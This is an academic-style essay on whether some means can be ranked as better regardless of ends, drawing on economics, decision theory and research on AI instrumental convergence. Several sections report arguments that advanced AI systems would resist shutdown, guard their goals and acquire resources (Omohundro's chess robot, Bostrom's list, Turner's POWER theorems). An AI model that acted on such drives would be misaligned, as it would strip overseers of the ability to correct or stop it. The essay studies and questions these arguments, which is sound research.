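# Can power, resources and general capability measure technical superiority without agreed ends?

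## The claim that some means are better whatever the ends

A means is whatever an agent uses to bring something about, and a final end is something an agent wants for its own sake. Technical superiority is a ranking of means, in which one method, machine or form of organisation is superior to another when it does the job better. Since people want different jobs done, many economists and philosophers hold that no such ranking makes sense until someone has chosen the ends. Others reply that certain means, among them money, energy, information, influence, computing power and general intelligence, help with nearly any end, so a technique that yields more of them is better whatever people want. If they are right, there is an ends-independent ranking of means, which stays the same whichever final ends one chooses. The dispute arises in economics and the philosophy of technology and, since about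 2008, in research on how advanced AI systems would behave.

Changing only the end can change which of two means is better. Suppose a risky seed yields six tonnes of grain in four years out of five and nothing in the fifth, while a steady seed yields four tonnes every year. Over ten years the risky seed yields 48 tonnes on average and the steady seed 40. A grain exporter who has savings and wants the largest total should sow the risky seed. A village that has no granary and wants never to go hungry should sow the steady one.

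Suppose two programs sort the same list on the same computer and print the same result, but one takes half the time and uses no more memory or electricity. It is hard to think of a user who would be better off with the slower program. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives a similar example of a software agent that could value more efficient algorithms because they let it think faster on the hardware it already has. Defenders of technical superiority reason from cases like these, while critics reason from cases like the seeds.

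### Ellul's "one best means"

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* that modern societies have more or less stopped choosing between methods. The book came out in French in 1954 and in English in 1964, according to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*. Ellul used "technique" to mean far more than machinery. His examples range from shaving to organising the Normandy landings, and include propaganda, medicine and public administration.

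Ellul distinguished the technical operation, which is any act that follows a method towards a particular end, from the technical phenomenon, in which people consciously compare methods by calculation. A swordsmith in Bechuanaland who arrives at a good blade without calculation performs a technical operation. An anthropologist who tabulates the efficiency of Zulu swords and arrows is taking part in the technical phenomenon. Ellul thought that such comparison reduces the many possible means to one. He described the result as "the quest of the one best means in every field", and he meant best "in the absolute sense", as a matter of numbers. He argued that nobody chooses between two methods whose results engineers have measured, any more than anyone chooses whether 4 is greater than 3, and that a machine could make the selection just as well. Ellul deplored this, but if his description is accurate,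 technical superiority is as objective as arithmetic.

The obvious objection is that "best" means "best for something", and Ellul himself more than once refers to a desired end or result. He wrote that reason selects the means "best adapted to the desired end", and that there is no choice of means "if a desired result is stipulated". *Technique and Control*, a commentary on his work, interprets him as saying that the technician starts from an organisation's goal, compares the costs and chances of success of the available means, and recommends the most efficient. It adds that the one best means depends on the knowledge and techniques of the day. On this reading, Ellul's ranking of means is determinate only because somebody has already fixed the goal.

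The arithmetic does not support Ellul's claim either, as one of his own cases shows. Industrialists sometimes give up a system of high production for one whose output is more constant but lower per head. Ellul called this an improvement "of the method in itself". Yet output per head has fallen, and, as in the case of the two seeds, the change is an improvement only for someone who now cares more about steadiness. The fact that 4 is greater than 3 settles a comparison when each method has a single number, but a person still has to decide which quantity that number measures.

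Even the engineering definition of efficiency depends on ends. Engineers define efficiency as useful output divided by input, so a boiler is 75 percent efficient when three quarters of the heat in the fuel ends up in the steam. The other quarter goes up the chimney or warms the boiler house. Because energy is conserved, counting all of the heat as output would make every boiler 100 percent efficient. Ranking boilers by efficiency therefore requires deciding which heat is useful, and that depends on what someone wants the boiler for.

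The economist Frank Knight applied the point to whole societies in his 1923 article "The Ethics of Competition", in a passage that DBx (2021) reprints in *Quotation of the Day*. He was arguing against the proposal, which he traced to Thorstein Veblen, that technicians should take control of industry from financiers. Knight answered that military experts, left to themselves, would spend all of society's productive power on the army and navy, and that doctors could use all of it, and more, for health. He argued that quantities of different kinds of goods can be added up only in units of value, and concluded that "mechanical or technical efficiency is a meaningless combination of words".

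Knight's examples show that experts in different fields would disagree about how to divide resources between fields, but they do not show that no two techniques are ever comparable. His argument also applies only when there is more than one kind of good to count. The two sorting programs produce the same thing, and the faster one uses less of one input and no more of any other, so they can be compared without units of value.

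### The reply from all-purpose means

Defenders of technical superiority can grant that a means is only ever good for something, and then deny that one must know for what. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some goods help with nearly every final end. These are convergent instrumental goods, such as money, energy, information and influence.
2. One can compare techniques by how much of these goods each of them yields from the same inputs.
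3. A technique that yields more of such a good is better for every end that the good helps with.
4. So one technique can be more effective than another even where people do not agree on ends.

Premise 1 covers "nearly every" end, not every end, and "nearly" has no definite meaning without a way to count ends. Premise 2 faces Knight's difficulty when one technique yields more energy and its rival more information, because comparing them then requires a rate of exchange between the two. Against premise 3, an end can benefit from some of a good without benefiting from more of it. The conclusion is only that some pairs of techniques can be ranked independently of ends, which is much weaker than a general measure.

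The idea behind premise 1 appears in Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which defines a man's power as his "present means to obtain some future apparent good". The word "some" leaves the good unspecified, and "apparent" leaves the person to judge what is good. Hobbes counted qualities such as strength, prudence and eloquence as natural powers, and things such as riches, reputation and friends as instrumental powers, which people use to acquire more. He rejected the highest good of the older moral philosophers and described happiness as a continual passage of desire from one object to the next. Yet he attributed to all mankind a restless desire of "power after power". He explained that people who would be content with a moderate amount pursue more because they cannot otherwise secure what they have. So in Hobbes the convergence on power comes at least partly from insecurity among rivals, and cannot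 be inferred from people's ends alone.

Hobbes defines power without mentioning any particular end, but he also saw that the value of a particular power changes with the situation. In the same chapter, he wrote that a man's worth is his price, which depends on "the need and judgement of another". An able general is worth a great deal in war and little in peace, while an uncorrupt judge is worth more in peace. Even riches count as power only when their owner is generous with them, since otherwise they attract envy and no friends.

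In political philosophy, John Rawls later gave a similar role to what he called primary goods. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied the idea to artificial agents in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume the following year. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In the transcript he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), his example is a robot that wants only to play chess, though the reasoning does not depend on that particular goal. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then play no more chess, and a reason to improve itself, because better algorithms would improve its play from then on. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, matter and free energy, because more of these helps with "almost all goals".

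Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A very capable agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about computing decimals of pi. That is disagreement about ends in an extreme form, and Bostrom thought one could still predict a good deal about what such agents would find useful. He listed five categories:

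- Self-preservation: an agent that is still around later can go on working for its goal.
- Goal-content integrity: an agent is more likely to promote its present goals in the future if it still has them then.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning tends to produce better decisions.
- Technological perfection: better technology turns a given set of inputs into valued outputs more efficiently.
- Resource acquisition: matter and energy, like technology, make it easier to build things.

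Bostrom's five instrumental values are not equally suited to measurement. An outsider can measure joules, tonnes or processor speed without asking whose they are. Goal-content integrity has no such unit, and keeping one's goals intact means something different for each agent. Technological perfection cannot be the measure of technology, since it is the thing to be measured. Its definition also depends on ends, because it includes the word "valued". Bostrom accepts this when he adds that one must judge a technology's costs and benefits by some specified agents' final values. The serious candidates are therefore resources, cognitive ability and the influence over other people that Hobbes had in mind.

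Bostrom's wording varies slightly. When he introduces the thesis, he writes of objectives that are useful for "almost any final goal", but his formal statement covers only "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", which can leave out a great many goals. The difference matters a good deal to someone who wants a measure of superiority that everybody must accept, including those whose ends fall outside the range, though it hardly matters to someone who wants to warn that many possible AI systems would seek resources.

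### Three readings of "better whatever the ends"

"Better whatever the ends" can mean at least three things. Economists represent an end by a utility function, a set of numbers for how much an agent values each outcome. Write V(A, u) for the best result that an agent with utility function u can expect when it has technique A. The claim that A is better than B might then mean any of the following:

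- Better for every end: V(A, u) is at least as high as V(B, u) for every u, and higher for some.
- Better for most ends: the ends for which V(A, u) is higher outnumber those for which V(B, u) is higher.
- Better on a weighted average: each end gets a weight w(u), and the sum of w(u) × V(A, u) over all ends is higher than the same sum for B.

The seeds can illustrate this if we add a better plough that improves results with the steady seed. The scores, out of ten, are invented.

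| Technique | Largest total harvest | No hungry year | Most land left as woodland | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky seed | 9 | 2 | 7 | 6.0 |
| Steady seed | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.3 |
| Steady seed with better plough | 7 | 9 | 6 | 7.3 |

If "better" means better for every end, the table shows only that the steady seed does better with the new plough than without it. The risky seed ranks neither above nor below either of these options. This is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked. Unranked options are not necessarily equal. If the risky seed were exactly as good as the steady seed both with and without the plough, then the plough would make no difference, but it improves the steady seed's results.

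An average gives each technique a single number, so it always produces a complete ordering, one that ranks every pair. With equal weights, the steady seed with the plough ranks first and the risky seed last. If the total harvest gets seven tenths of the weight and the rest is split evenly, the risky seed wins by 7.65 to 7.15. Whoever sets the weights decides how much each end matters, which is a large part of what the critics said someone would have to do. An average also assumes that a point in one column is worth as much as a point in another.

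Counting ends gives a different answer again. The risky seed beats each of its rivals on two ends out of three, so it is better for most ends, although it has the lowest equal-weight average and would leave the village starving one year in five. Counting ends can also produce a circular ranking, which no sensible agent would have. Omohundro describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, wasting time and energy, and never improve its position by its own standards. A count of ends produces the same circle if one end ranks the cities Memphis, New York, Chicago, another ranks them New York, Chicago, Memphis, and a third ranks them Chicago, Memphis, New York. Memphis then beats New York by two ends to one, New York beats Chicago, and Chicago beats Memphis. Voting theorists call this pattern Condorcet's paradox. "Better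 for most ends" may therefore fail to be an ordering, even when each end ranks the options consistently.

Ellul's comparison with 3 and 4 calls for a complete ordering. Omohundro's "almost all goals" supports, at best, a claim about most ends.

### Being useful and being pursued

Much of the recent argument about instrumental convergence concerns what AI systems will do, and its conclusions are easily misapplied to other questions. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) points out that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims. The first, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization, and Thorstad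 rejects the inference. He observes that money would help with many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness, the welfare of others and the rule of law.

Thorstad criticizes the argument that AI systems will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. That argument needs a much stronger version of Goal Pursuit, while the claim about measurement needs only Goal Realization. Money is just as useful to a person who refuses to steal it, and Thorstad says he does not doubt its usefulness. His criticism, which extends to the formal theorems that later authors built on Bostrom's idea, can therefore succeed completely without weakening the claim about measurement. Conversely, if people or machines everywhere turned out to chase power, that would be weak evidence that power serves every end, because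 they might be chasing it out of habit or, for Hobbes's reason, to keep what they already have.

The bank robber is a problem for premise 3, though. Robbery may well yield more money per hour than a salary, but Thorstad would still rank it lower because some of his ends concern how he gets the money. People can have ends about the process a technique uses as well as about what it produces. The comparison between the two sorting programs seemed to hold whatever the ends partly because hardly anyone minds how a computer sorts a list.

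## When one set of means is better for every end

The strictest of the three readings, "better for every end", is what decision theorists call dominance. It sometimes holds because an agent that can do everything its rival can do, and something more, can always copy the rival, and so need never do worse, whatever it wants.

### Larger option sets

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney made this idea exact. He describes an agent's position by its option set, which contains every lottery the agent could bring about. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome, and there are finitely many outcomes, with at least three. The agent may choose between its options at random, and it picks the lottery with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Tarsney concedes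 that expected utility maximisation is a substantive assumption about how rational agents choose, but it leaves open which outcomes they like.

Power, for Tarsney, is the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries. Two of his definitions of "wider" bear on dominance:

- Inclusion: position A gives at least as much power as position B if every lottery available in B is also available in A.
- Interiority: A gives more power than B if B's option set lies wholly inside A's, away from the edges, so that one can alter any lottery in B slightly in any direction and still have a lottery in A.

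If position A offers every lottery that position B does, an agent in A can choose whatever they would have chosen in B, so the best lottery in A is at least as good for every utility function. Tarsney also proves that if A contains a lottery that B lacks, A is strictly better for some utility functions. He uses the hyperplane separation theorem, by which a flat boundary can always be drawn between a closed convex region and a point outside it. (A region is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, as an option set does when the agent can randomise.) Lotteries with equal expected utility lie along a flat boundary, so the boundary between B and the extra lottery corresponds to a utility function that ranks this lottery above everything in B.

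Likewise, if B's option set contains even one lottery that A's lacks, B is better for some utility function. So A is at least as good as B for every end if and only if A's option set includes all of B's.

Inclusion still allows ties, since an agent whose favourite lottery is already in B gains nothing from A. Interiority removes them. If we take an agent's best lottery in B and move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, the new lottery is better for that agent, and it is still in A because B lies in A's interior. A is therefore strictly better for every agent except one with a uniform utility function, which values all outcomes equally.

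Suppose there are three possible outcomes and an agent can aim at any one of them. With toolkit B, the chosen outcome happens with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.25. With toolkit A, the chosen outcome has probability 0.7 and each of the others 0.15. The owner of A can imitate B exactly by picking her target at random. To get the lottery (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), she aims at the first outcome with probability 7/11 and at each of the others with probability 2/11. For an agent with utilities (1, 0.4, 0), the best expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.60 with B and 0.7 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.76 with A. In general, A's lead is 0.3 times the gap between the utility of the agent's best outcome and the average utility of all three, which is zero only if the agent values all three equally.

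Toolkit C is more specialised. Its owner can have (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) or any random mixture of these. The table gives the highest expected utility that agents with different ends can get from each toolkit.

| Utilities of the three outcomes | Toolkit B | Toolkit A | Toolkit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.4, 0) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| (0.4, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
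| (1, 1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

A beats B in every row, but A and C are unranked because C gives a higher chance of the first outcome (0.9) and A gives a higher chance of the second (0.7). C is unranked even against B, a weak toolkit. Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

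Tarsney applies the two relations to some of the usual convergent instrumental goods. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing, so the survivor's option set includes the destroyed agent's. Money, energy and compute would give interiority if they raised an agent's chances at whatever it might attempt. Tarsney calls this connection "a bit more tenuous", because supposing that generic resources help with every end takes a good deal of idealisation. If money improved only the odds of the first outcome, more of it would be like adding C's first lottery to toolkit B, which would benefit only some people, though it would harm no one.

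The results also depend on how one lists the outcomes. The list above leaves out which toolkit the agent used. If it distinguished "the first outcome, by means of A" from "the first outcome, by means of B", the two option sets would share no lotteries, so neither could include the other. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow calls decisions with such detailed outcomes "grand world" decisions, and he thinks real-world agents face them. He proves that in a grand-world decision every available act is the uniquely rational choice for infinitely many possible sets of desires. Dominance can therefore hold for every end about what happens but fail for ends about how it happens, such as Thorstad's unwillingness to rob a bank.

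### Tests that are better for everybody

Statisticians had studied the same relation, inclusion, for information long before. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) adopted a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. An experiment here is any source of evidence, such as a medical test, whose results have known probabilities in each possible state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, whatever actions are open to a person, the patterns of expected losses she could achieve with the first include all those she could achieve with the second.

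Blackwell's theorem shows that this relation holds exactly when the second experiment is a degraded copy, or "garbling", of the first, which is a condition on the experiments alone. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes an experiment as a matrix P, with a row for each state and a column for each result. Experiment Q is a garbling of P if PM = Q for some matrix M of scrambling probabilities that are the same in every state. One half of the theorem again follows by copying, because anyone who has P can scramble its results and act as if they came from Q. For the other half, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses a separating hyperplane, as Tarsney does. If no scrambling of P yields Q, the hyperplane gives a decision in which somebody does better with Q than with P. Blackwell's 1951 proof covered only two possible states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent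 Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with the equivalence for experiments with finitely many results, and removes that restriction.

Suppose a patient is either ill or healthy. One test gives the right answer 90 percent of the time in both cases, and another does so 70 percent of the time. Anyone with the first test can imitate the second by reversing a quarter of the first test's results at random, since 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. So nobody who uses the result only to make decisions has reason to prefer the 70 percent test, however common they think the illness is and however they weigh a missed case against a needless treatment.

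A test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 detects 90 percent of the ill and clears 60 percent of the healthy. A second test has the two figures reversed. Blackwell's criterion for cases with two states and two results compares the probabilities of illness after each result, starting from even odds. One test is more informative than another exactly when its lower probability is at least as low and its higher probability is at least as high. The probabilities are 0.14 and 0.69 for the sensitive test and 0.31 and 0.86 for the specific test, so neither test is more informative than the other.

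People can easily disagree about which of the two tests is better. Suppose that half of a doctor's patients are ill, and that she counts a needless treatment as a loss of 1 and a missed case as a loss of 5. With the sensitive test, her expected loss is 0.45 per patient. The specific test is worthless to her, because even a patient who tests negative has a 31 percent chance of being ill, so she should treat everybody anyway, at an expected loss of 0.5 per patient. For a colleague who counts a needless treatment as 5 and a missed case as 1, the specific test is useful and the sensitive test is worthless.

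With three states the relation is very fragile. In a case adapted from Blackwell, a tank is empty, half full or full. One indicator light never comes on when the tank is empty, comes on half the time when it is half full, and always comes on when it is full. A second light comes on 49, 50 and 52 percent of the time in those three states. Neither light is better for every purpose, although the first seems to be. Scrambling the first light can produce only lights whose middle figure is exactly halfway between the other two, and 50 is not halfway between 49 and 52. Suppose someone wants to bet on whether the tank is half full. She gives that an even chance, and thinks the tank is otherwise as likely to be empty as full. The first light is useless to her, because it comes on half the time whether the tank is half full or not. The second gives her a little information, because it comes on very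 slightly less often when the tank is half full.

According to *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019), requiring all agents to agree leaves many pairs of experiments unranked, and some authors have ranked more pairs by considering only certain families of decisions. This restriction excludes some of the ways people might use the evidence.

A related theorem concerns whether to gather evidence at all. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it acts. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs the proof. Write f(j, k) for what act j contributes to expected utility in the cases where the observation has result k. An agent that observes first can pick the best act for each result, while an agent that does not must pick one act for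 all of them. Good's theorem then follows from the inequality

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The two sides are equal if some single act is best after every result.

Hosiasson, a Polish logician who anticipated Good in 1931, used the example of a photographer who must decide whether to travel to a country town where he can take pictures only in fine weather. To add some figures, suppose that he gains 10 if it is fine, loses 6 if it rains and thinks the two equally likely. His expected gain is 2 if he goes and 0 if he stays at home. If he first hears a forecast that is right 70 percent of the time, he goes only when it predicts fine weather, and his expected gain rises to 2.6. If he gained 20 in fine weather instead of 10, he would go whatever the forecast, and hearing it would add nothing to his expected gain.

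### When extra options hurt

All these results assume that the better-equipped agent can ignore what it has no use for, which economists call free disposal. It can scramble a test result, disregard a forecast or leave a tool unused. The results also assume that nobody else acts differently because the agent has the extra options. Both assumptions are often false.

Having more options most plainly fails to be better for every end when getting or keeping them takes time, effort or other resources. Gallow says that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take. He adds that choosing from a longer menu takes more deliberation, so it can be rational to prefer a curated list. Bostrom mentions the resources needed to learn a new technology and integrate it with what is already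 there. He also suggests that even intelligence may not be worth maintaining, using the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

A ranked pair can become unranked when getting the better toolkit has a downside, because the size of its advantage depends on ends even though the direction does not. Suppose that anyone who tries to get toolkit A in place of B runs a 20 percent risk of ending up with her worst outcome. An agent with utilities (1, 0.4, 0) should try, since 0.8 × 0.76 is about 0.61 and she has only 0.60 with B. An agent with utilities (1, 1, 0), who only wants to avoid the third outcome, should stay with B, since 0.8 × 0.85 is 0.68 and she already has 0.75. Tarsney points out that where interiority holds, every agent who is not indifferent will accept some risk to reach the better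 position, if the risk is small enough. In this example, everyone should accept a risk of 11 percent, no one should accept a risk of 29 percent, and for risks in between the answer depends on what the agent wants.

An extra option can also be harmful when an agent expects to be tempted by it. Tarsney assumes that agents are certain that their utilities will not change and that they will keep maximising them. Gallow mentions Ulysses, who had no such certainty. He expected the Sirens' song to make him steer for the rocks, so he removed that option by having his crew tie him to the mast.

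Other people's reactions can have the same effect. Bostrom observes that an agent may miss out on beneficial deals if its partners cannot trust it to keep its word. Suppose that a seller would gain 3 from an honest sale and 10 from taking the money and sending nothing. A buyer who knows this will not pay, so the seller gets 0. If the seller deposits the goods with a third party who will release them on payment, he loses the option to cheat but ends up better off, because the buyer now pays and he gets 3.

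These cases are consistent with the theorem about inclusion. Tarsney's option sets contain lotteries over final outcomes, and the untrusted seller cannot bring about an honest sale. He has more acts available than if he had committed himself to honesty, but his option set does not include the one he would then have. The cases do make measurement harder, though. An observer can list an agent's tools and permissions without knowing its ends, but to work out its option set, she must also know how others will respond and what the agent will do later, and both may depend on what it wants. For example, a seller whom everyone knew to hate cheating would not need the third party.

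Free information can hurt for similar reasons. Gallow imagines an AI system that wants only paperclips and deals with people who can predict its choices perfectly. At the last stage, the system can hand over one paperclip or keep it. If the predictors foresaw that it would hand one over, they have already awarded it 100. At an earlier stage, it can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning what they predicted. Gallow supposes that the system does whatever it would be most glad to learn it had done. If it knows the prediction, it will keep the last paperclip, since the award is already settled. The predictors will have foreseen this, so it ends up with nothing. If it does not know, it will hand the paperclip over, because doing so is evidence that it received the award, and it ends up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. So it should give up the 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, unless it can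 bind itself in advance to hand over the last paperclip, in which case it ends up with 99.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists conditions for Good's theorem, including that acts do not affect the probabilities of the states and that the agent's preferences are consistent over time. Bostrom adds that the usual model treats knowledge as valuable only for its uses and assumes that others cannot observe the agent's internal state. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false".

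### Are the results true by definition?

Gallow has a different objection to claims that power is always useful. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, then of course more of it is worth having, but in the same sense so are free birthday candles and a free ability to dance the Macarena. Thorstad similarly finds it unsurprising that agents would seek power when theorems define it as being in a better position to achieve one's goals.

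Tarsney replies that the definition Gallow attacks refers to the agent's own ends, whereas inclusion and interiority do not. An observer can check whether one option set contains another without knowing what anyone wants. Tarsney grants that his proofs are elementary but thinks the results have content, because they cover survival and information as special cases and imply that agents will take risks for a better position.

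This seems right as far as it goes, and the distinction between his two relations also helps explain the candles example. A free box of candles enlarges an option set in one direction, which is enough for inclusion, but people with no use for candles gain nothing. Interiority requires a gain for everyone who is not indifferent, and no definition guarantees that money or energy provides it. Blackwell's theorem is even further from a tautology, because it is not obvious that all possible users should agree on which of two tests is better exactly when one is a scrambled version of the other.

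Triviality also matters less for ranking techniques than for Gallow's own question of what a superintelligent system would do. A truism can be useful for ranking techniques, provided that it applies to some actual techniques.

### How often real techniques qualify

Tarsney thinks real agents will "rarely if ever" face options ranked by inclusion or interiority, since most choices open some possibilities and close others. He regards the two relations as idealisations that, like the free information in Good's theorem, can still approximately describe some real choices. The two sorting programs come close to the ideal case, because whoever has the faster one can imitate the slower one by waiting.

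Larger technologies usually affect people other than their owners. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but Bostrom notes that the Luddite weavers may have had good reasons to oppose them, since they expected the looms to make their skills obsolete. The looms gave mill owners more options but left weavers with fewer. An owner also cannot always leave a technique unused. Bostrom suggests that a world government unsure of its own stability might decline to develop technologies that would make rebellion easier, even if they had some good uses.

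There are still real cases of dominance, and Blackwell describes one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 percent of a population carry a certain gene and 30 percent have a certain disease. A researcher wants to know whether carriers get the disease at the ordinary rate of 30 percent or at a rate of 60 percent. She can sample carriers or non-carriers and check them for the disease, or sample patients or healthy people and check them for the gene. If she starts from even odds, a single observation changes her probability for the higher rate as follows.

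| Group sampled | If the person has the other characteristic | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 67% | 36% |
| Patients | 67% | 49% |
| Healthy people | 36% | 51% |
| Non-carriers | 49% | 51% |

By Blackwell's criterion, sampling the rarest group, here the carriers, is at least as good as any other method for every decision that depends on the answer. Sampling non-carriers is the worst, and the criterion does not rank sampling patients against sampling healthy people. This is about as close as one can get to Ellul's "one best means". But the ranking compares samples of the same size. Only one person in twenty is a carrier, so carriers take longer to find, and the ranking does not cover the choice a researcher on a fixed budget may have to make between a few carriers and a larger number of patients.

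## Theorems about means that serve most ends

One option set rarely contains all of another, so dominance leaves most pairs of techniques unranked. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) weakened "every end" to "most ends". By this standard, the better position needs only a counterpart to each outcome the worse one offers, rather than the same outcome. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems would tend to seek power, but their theorems compare how many goals each position suits, so the results are also relevant to whether some means are better for most people.

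### POWER as an average over goals

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds that change in steps. At each step, the world is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent observes the state and chooses an action. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state, regardless of how the agent reached the current one. A reward function R assigns each state a number, which the agent receives as a reward whenever it is in that state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. Turner and colleagues describe the world without a reward function, then vary the reward function, which represents the agent's final end.

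Their main example has eight states. From the start, the agent can enter a left-hand room or a right-hand room, or shut down, and it can never return to the start. Shutdown is a terminal state, meaning the agent stays there for ever once it enters. Each room has an entrance, an upper position and a lower position. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either position or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay only in the lower position and has to go straight back down from the upper one.

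The measure of how good a state is for goals in general is POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the ordinary word:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent starting in state s can expect under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can't control it. E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions, with the agent free to act differently for each, so POWER is a weighted average over ends. The discounts on all future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor at the front turns the total into an average reward per step. Without that factor, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

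Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down collects the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2, so the shutdown state has POWER 1/2. An agent in the lower position of the right-hand room goes to whichever of the two positions has the higher reward and stays there. The higher of two such rewards averages 2/3, so the lower position has POWER 2/3.

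In the left-hand room, call the reward of the lower position a and that of the upper position b. If a is higher, an agent in the lower position stays there and collects a at every step. If b is higher, it alternates between the two positions, collecting b, a, b, a and so on. In both cases it gets the higher reward on odd-numbered steps and a on even-numbered steps. The higher reward averages 2/3 and a averages 1/2, so discounting gives (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

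| Position | POWER | At γ = 0.1 | At γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left-hand room, lower position | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Right-hand room, lower position | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Turner explains the idea less formally in a blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. With n final states to choose from, a patient agent can expect a reward of n/(n + 1) per step, so a second choice raises POWER from 0.50 to 0.67, but a tenth raises it only from 0.90 to 0.91. Turner also points out that POWER depends on how patient the agent is. If one flatmate chooses today's ice cream shop and the other chooses where they will live next year, the first has gained short-term POWER and the second long-term POWER. To put numbers on a similar case, suppose a hall opens directly onto two rooms, while a corridor leads, one step later, to a choice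 of six. The hall has POWER 2/3 at any discount rate γ. The corridor has (1 − γ)/2 + 6γ/7, which is 0.54 for an impatient agent (γ = 0.1) and 0.82 for a patient one (γ = 0.9). Patience is part of what an agent wants, so to that extent the ranking depends on ends.

### Counting relabelled goals

The figures in the table hold for one distribution of goals, and the ranking changes with the distribution. If every goal rewarded only shutdown, for example, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a comparison that does not depend on a single distribution. They take any reward function and permute it, reassigning the same rewards to different states. The set of all reward functions produced this way is called its orbit. (One can permute a whole distribution of reward functions the same way.) One state has more POWER than another "for most" goals if,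 in every orbit, at least as many members give the first state more POWER as give the second state more.

In one example of such a vote, one of the eight states has a reward of 3, another has a reward of 2 and the rest have none, which gives 56 possible arrangements. At γ = 0.9, the lower position of the right-hand room has more POWER in 24 of them, and the lower position of the left-hand room has more in 20. They tie in the other 12, where neither position can reach either reward. The difference comes from the two arrangements with the 3 on the upper left position and the 2 in the right-hand room. An agent on the left can collect the 3 only every other step, which comes to about 1.58 per step after discounting, while an agent on the right can collect the 2 at every step. So "most" can mean a narrow majority or a tie. With a single reward of 1 and nothing else, each lower position has more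 POWER in two arrangements, and they tie in the other four.

The right-hand room cannot lose such a vote, whatever rewards one starts with. Suppose that R gives the left more POWER than the right. Let R′ be the same reward function after swapping the rewards of the two upper positions with each other and those of the two lower positions with each other. An agent on the right under R′ can copy whatever an agent on the left would do under R, and so does at least as well. For the same reason, an agent on the left under R′ does no better than an agent on the right under R. Putting these together,

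right under R′ ≥ left under R > right under R ≥ left under R′.

So R′ favours the right-hand room. Every R that favours the left-hand room has such an R′, and no two have the same one.

This is the copying argument behind dominance, except that the better-placed agent copies only the pattern of the other agent's lotteries, with different outcomes. An agent who wants to be in the left-hand room gains nothing from the right-hand room's extra freedom, so the result cannot hold for every end. Ties aside, it holds for at least half of each orbit. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting the members of an orbit equally is an assumption, since some may be more likely than others.

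Each vote also compares only two states. For most goals, the shutdown state generally has less POWER than the left-hand room, and for most goals, the left-hand room has less than the right-hand room. But the whole ranking need not hold for most goals, because the two majorities may consist of different goals, as in Condorcet's paradox.

### Keeping options open and avoiding shutdown

More POWER in a state does not by itself make going there the best choice, so Turner and colleagues prove separate results about which actions are optimal. The first result compares two actions that lead into different parts of the environment, which the agent can reach only through those two actions. If what the agent can do after the first action contains a relabelled copy of what it can do after the second, then the first action is optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate. In the example, going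 right is optimal for more relabellings than going left.

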